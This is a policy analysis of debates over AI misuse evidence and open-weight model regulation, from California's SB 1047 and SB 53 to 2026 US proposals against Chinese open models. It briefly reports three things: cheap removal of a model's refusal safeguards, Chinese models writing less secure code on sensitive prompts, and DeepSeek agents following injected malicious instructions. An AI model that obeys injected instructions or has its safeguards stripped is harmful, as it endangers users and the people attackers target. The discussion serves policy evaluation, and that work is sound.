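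The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of an AI company. In an article for *Fortune*, she argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, discourage open releases and leave university researchers without models to study. She was disputing the remedy, so someone could accept all the alarming findings about biological weapons and still agree with her about liability.

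A letter from faculty and students, many of them at the University of California, made similar complaints about open models and also called forecasts of AI risk unscientific. Eight California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, in part because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties.

That claim fairly described the experiments published by August 2024. It was weaker as an argument against SB 1047, because the bill covered future models larger than any in those experiments, and one of its main requirements was to test them. The small studies couldn't show that such models would be dangerous or that testing them was unnecessary.

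### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main stated reason was that it regulated models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings.

In the veto message, Newsom also called for regulation based on empirical evidence and science, as Bommasani, Arora and colleagues had in an article addressed to lawmakers that month. Li co-wrote the article, and Newsom named her as an adviser on future AI rules on the day of the veto, so the academics clearly had access to him. But his message doesn't cite any study or critique or mention open weights, and in it he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

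At a technology conference in San Francisco less than two weeks earlier, Newsom had expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers and had distinguished demonstrable risks of AI from hypothetical ones. The general argument about evidence and the campaign for open models therefore had some documented influence, but there is no documented influence from specific criticisms of the misuse studies, such as their lack of control groups.

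Industry pressure explains the veto at least as well. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. In the veto message, the governor boasted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The industry wasn't united, however, as Anthropic had concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor's criticism of size thresholds also suggests that protecting open models wasn't his main concern, because acting on it would have brought more of them under regulation.

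### From the veto to SB 53

The academics' influence is much clearer in what followed. Newsom asked Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who headed the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a group of experts. Bommasani was a lead writer of the group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Li and Bommasani were both prominent supporters of a high standard of evidence.

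The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, and that the state collect reports of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It did not argue against regulation. It said that evidence of biological and similar risks had grown since the draft three months earlier, citing what AI companies had reported about their own models. One example was Anthropic's decision to strengthen the protections on Claude Opus 4.

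Critics had distrusted company reports in 2023, and for good reason. By 2025 companies published much more about their tests than Amodei had told the Senate, but not enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An expert who wanted better evidence could therefore take the new reports seriously and ask for a law requiring more detail.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a report when they release a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing weights counts as a release, so open models get no exemption. The European Union, by contrast, exempts open models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

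SB 53 neither forbids developers from releasing dangerous models nor makes them generally liable for misuse. In the terms used by Casper and colleagues, California replaced a substantive rule with a process rule. The law's findings cite the expert report, so this is the best-documented case of academics influencing a state decision. Politics also helped, because the new bill would cost companies much less, Anthropic endorsed it, and Congress's failure to pass a national AI law strengthened the case for a state one.

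The law keeps a version of the old exclusion, under which a risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a new model by pointing to an older open model that gives the same dangerous answers. This avoids a problem with NTIA's test, in which the baseline rises with every release.

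### The Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and called for a plan to preserve American dominance in the field. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July, encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to publish weights. Under the plan, the government would help researchers and start-ups get computing power, and NTIA would promote open models among small businesses.

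The Trump administration's plan supported open models for the sake of innovation, academic research, organizations with sensitive data, and what it called geostrategic value. Open models could become global standards, and the administration wanted those standards to be American. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published the weights of its R1 model on the day Trump took office, and the model's quality had surprised many people in Washington. The plan doesn't cite Kapoor and colleagues, the RAND study or any other work in the dispute over misuse experiments.

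The timing also makes the academic critique an unlikely cause of federal officials' growing enthusiasm for open weights. Between NTIA's report and the Action Plan, the evidence on biology became more worrying. OpenAI's o3 outscored most of the virologists who took SecureBio's test, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. That evidence should have made officials somewhat more cautious. Competition with China and the change of administration explain their enthusiasm much better.

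The administration's plan still warned that AI might help people make biological weapons or attack computers, and it asked government experts to test leading models for such risks. It also proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This proposal fits the critics' preference for controls on steps that come after the release of model weights. It is also close to what Esvelt's group had recommended after the MIT classroom exercise, and it doesn't depend on knowing how much a chatbot helps.

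## Proposals in 2026 to restrict Chinese open-weight models

American support for open weights came under strain a year after the Action Plan, when the most discussed new open model was Chinese. Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, calls it the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. By then, officials in Washington were discussing how to discourage American companies from using such models.

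### Measures left over from 2025

Most of the ideas proposed in 2026 dated from the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four that officials considered in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Two security offices considered a public warning about Chinese AI labs. The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce also drafted rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains.

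Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, still suggested that the government opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). By July 2026 some of the opponents of regulation had left, and Kimi K3 was cheap and nearly as good as the leading American models. One of Axios's sources expected slower pressure rather than a ban, through procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and publicity aimed at companies that used Chinese models.

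Fear of cyberattacks was one reason for the revived interest, but the administration's public case was about theft. On July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training one model on another's outputs. He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips through a site in Thailand, as ComplexDiscovery recounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. These accusations would be just as serious if Moonshot had kept its weights private. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that the administration focused on theft because it could then act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

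The next day the British and American testing institutes published their joint assessment, which found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. This was relevant to misuse, but it came out after officials had made their accusations and had no bearing on whether Moonshot had copied anything.

### The letter and Anthropic's reply

Technology companies answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. PPC Land counted 77 signatory organizations when the letter appeared on July 24, and the number later passed 230. The signers argued that open weights increase competition, lower prices and let customers keep control of their data. They conceded that the models carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them after release.

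Google and OpenAI signed within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading American developer to decline. Both sides of the debate had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while closed developers would gain if their cheapest competitors disappeared. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition.

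Dario Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, and he thought this fear applied whether or not the weights were public. His second concern was misuse by other people. He believed open models might pose a higher risk of cyber and biological attacks, but argued that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

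This is a strong objection to the proposed bans, and it came from a company that would have profited from one. Instead of a ban, Amodei supported stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He also disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that attackers would have the advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while producing a defense takes years. He gave no measurements and wanted pre-release testing to settle the question. Such tests could measure how much a model helps an attacker, but whether defenders can keep up also depends on how fast people can make and distribute vaccines.

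Amodei didn't say in his statement what should happen when an open model fails a mandatory test. If failure stops the release, the policy is a ban on some open models, decided case by case. He could support that and still oppose a ban on the whole category, but people who want weights published would have a real disagreement with him. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it shares that interest.

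### Decisions since July

The White House's voluntary testing framework, completed around the end of July, lets companies submit closed models to the government before release and does not restrict open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes two critics of this choice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought it might help Chinese open-source companies, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Their criticisms concerned competition rather than the evidence of misuse.

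Even before Kimi K3, the U.S. government had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid worsening relations with China, according to a June Reuters story in Malay Mail (2026). After the accusations against Moonshot, the Commerce Department began investigating Chinese companies' access to American chips. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an official said talks about adding Moonshot to the list were preliminary.

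In September three security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By November the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published on November 20 as *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The aim was to discourage that use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Apparently none of the four measures from 2025 had taken effect, although the September advisory resembled a broader warning that officials had once shelved.

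### The House report on misuse

Also on November 20, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China announced the findings in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which says the investigation focused on where the models come from, their data and training, possible unauthorized distillation, and how companies acquire them. The announcement does not list misuse by criminals or terrorists as a focus.

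In their foreword to the report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Zhipu is also known as Z.ai, so the model is presumably GLM-5.3. The chairmen add that the National Institute of Standards and Technology called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

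They also warn that anyone can remove its safeguards cheaply. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of roughly the first 20 pages, reports that the share of requests the model refused fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. The MIT hackathon's organizers had spent about $200 to do something similar to Llama-2 in 2023. These figures do not measure how much the models' answers help an attacker.

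The chairmen's most direct evidence is the break-ins at South Korean financial institutions, including banks, in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Kapoor and colleagues could not find a real attack like this, with actual victims, for open models in early 2024. But nobody has shown what the attacker could have done with another model or with ordinary hacking tools, which weakens the case as evidence for restricting weights. And if the attacker used DeepSeek's own online service, public weights made no difference to the attack.

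All of this evidence is about hacking, not biology. Neither the foreword nor Bot Mutiny's summary mentions an uplift study. NIST's ranking implies a comparison with earlier open models, so it suggests that Zhipu's model added to what attackers could already download, but it doesn't show how much.

The other comparison, with Mythos Preview, indicates how far China trails the United States. The chairmen say that in September Zhipu matched a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That implies a lag of about five months, within the four to seven months that Britain's AISI had estimated in July. The chairmen nonetheless conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. A model five months behind could now be more dangerous than before, and that supports their alarm better than a claim that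 the lag has disappeared.

Much of the report is about other dangers:

| Concern | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. DoorDash said replacing one embedded model could take up to six months. |
| Copying | US agencies judged that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns against American models. |
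| Hidden behavior | Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. |
| Influence and ties to the state | The chairmen say the developers increasingly answer to Beijing, and an annex covers Zhipu and a cyber branch of the Chinese military. |

The evidence on insecure code has a clearer baseline than most of the misuse evidence. The security firm CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive prompts raised the chance of severe flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code by as much as half. The study compared the model with itself, so the general quality of its code can't explain the difference. It doesn't show that anyone planted the behavior, but a company choosing a model can weigh the risk without knowing whether it was deliberate.

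### Twelve recommendations

Smalley (2026) lists the main proposals in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the AI components in a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process.

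These measures address the concerns about dependence and hidden flaws. Keeping a Chinese model out of a power company's control system could protect the company from faults in the model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the company. The measures most relevant to such a criminal don't require anyone to restrict weights. They are in the longest of the five groups of recommendations, which deals with sharing threat information and strengthening defenses.

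The first recommendation is also hard to reconcile with misuse as the main motive. An American open-weight model as capable as Zhipu's would help criminals about as much, and nobody could recall it either. The proposal makes sense if the chairmen's main worry is who supplies American companies. The administration has acted similarly, accusing Moonshot of theft while supporting open models in general.

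Misuse is still prominent in the wider debate. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described Amodei's argument that open-weight models are harder to keep safe. A commentary in Lawfare argues that the debate over open weights has focused mostly on bioweapons, hacking, censorship and data leaks, which are real risks but not the largest issue. This description fits much of the public debate, but in the American government's case against Chinese models, hacking is now one argument among several and biology hardly appears.

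### What the evaluations compare

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, runs the government's tests of Chinese models. It has published five reports on these models since January 2025, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August essay in Just Security by a former State Department official. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking or online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

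A refusal rate helps show what a casual user can get from a model, but it is a poor guide to the marginal risk of open weights. A determined user might get almost as much help from a DeepSeek model that refused everything as from the one tested, and the test did not compare the model's help with what users could already find on the internet.

The Washington Times (2026) quotes a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, as stating that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This widely quoted figure apparently concerns attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads, so the victim is the person using the model. That is a good reason for companies to avoid DeepSeek agents or limit what they can access, but it is not a reason to think DeepSeek helps attackers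 write better attacks.

Like Anthropic's ratios, this one also hides the starting rate. DeepSeek's agents might have obeyed 12% of such instructions or nearly all of them.

Other evaluations compare the capabilities of Chinese and American models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. The Decoder describes a CAISI chart that has tracked the hacking ability of both countries' models since early 2025, using a scale like chess ratings. Such charts help officials judge the race with China, but estimating marginal risk would require comparing each new model with what attackers could already use.

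The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came closer to doing that. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. That gap is a rough measure of what Kimi K3 added to existing open models. As TechInformed notes, the steps do not involve equal amounts of work, and the later ones require more specialist knowledge, so the advance could be larger than it appears.

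CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities as well as by how far behind they are. OpenAI's gpt-oss team had similarly wanted developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

CAISI's assessments may also be distrusted because it belongs to the department that would decide on blacklisting. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months. The essay recommends standing joint assessments with allied governments, partly because Beijing would find them harder to dismiss as protectionism. Joint tests would be more credible, but they would have the same gap as national ones if they measured only refusals.

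### From testing standards to rules for hosts

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes both a hurried ban and doing nothing. It proposes that NIST write standards for trustworthy models. The standards would cover hidden backdoors, ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and resistance to trick prompts and hijacking. Cloud companies and business customers would adopt them voluntarily at first, and federal purchasing rules would later require them. The author estimates that $60 million a year would pay for robust testing, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

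This would improve the evidence, especially if CAISI published every result promptly. But the proposed standards combine dangers that call for different remedies. Chinese propaganda in a model's output, for example, may not harm a company that uses the model to sort invoices, and testing for it doesn't show whether the model can write exploits. Officials would learn little about misuse from a single pass mark covering both. The author already expects no Chinese model to come close to passing, so it would be wise to publish the thresholds before running the tests.

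The essay identifies a Commerce Department program for foreign technology in American supply chains as a way to impose restrictions. The department could use it to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese online services. In 2024 it banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, regardless of how well they worked, on the grounds that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. A similar ban on Moonshot would require evidence of the company's ties to Chinese security services but no evidence of misuse.

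The other precedent is a January 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, which covered a category of products instead of a single company. The essay suggests that the government could use test results to decide which models, developers and uses a similar AI rule would cover. Misuse research could matter then, but only if the government included helping outside attackers among the risks the rule was meant to reduce.

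Hosting companies do little to check the models they offer. According to the essay, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model before hosting it. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves the safety assessment to customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes ineffective export controls, also argues that policymakers should pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models.

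The executive order that the White House considered in 2025 would have gone much further. A host can test a model for known faults, but nobody can guarantee that a model with billions of parameters has no hidden ones, so requiring a guarantee would probably have amounted to a ban. Hosts would have been liable for security breaches, so to reduce misuse the government would have to give them a different duty, such as watching for customers who use a model to attack others.

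### After the download

Once attackers have a copy of the weights, most of these proposals don't affect them directly:

| Measure | Who has to comply | Effect on an attacker who has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | American companies | None |
| Bar on government and infrastructure use | Agencies, contractors and operators | None |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | American companies | None |
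| Entity List or chip controls | Suppliers of the developer | None now, but may delay the next model |
| Duties on hosting companies | American hosts | Harder to rent a large model, but no effect on private machines |
| Mandatory testing | Developers within the government's reach | None, unless testing stops the release |

The Zhipu case shows the limits of blacklisting. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* described Zhipu as already on the Entity List in August, and in September its model alarmed the American developer whom the House chairmen cite. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf had integrated Zhipu models. Axios wrote that listing a Chinese developer would effectively cut off American access to its models without a license, but listing Zhipu evidently hadn't done that. The listing may have slowed the company by limiting its access to American technology, though one case isn't enough to tell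 by how much.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, because restricting them could delay future Chinese models, both open and closed. For this reason, Amodei sees chip controls as mainly a defense against authoritarian states and only indirectly against misuse. According to an earlier article in Just Security, controls on exporting American open weights would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access, but would do little about misuse inside the United States. These controls also wouldn't apply to a model that a Chinese company publishes in China.

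Hosting is the more promising point of control for very large models. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding them requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that much hardware, and many would have to rent it. That gives American hosts a chance to spot some attacks, though attackers could use a foreign host or rent bare machines and load the weights themselves. Monitoring by hosts also doesn't work for small models that run on a laptop. A duty to look for misuse would have to cover American open models too, because an attacker can rent those just as easily.
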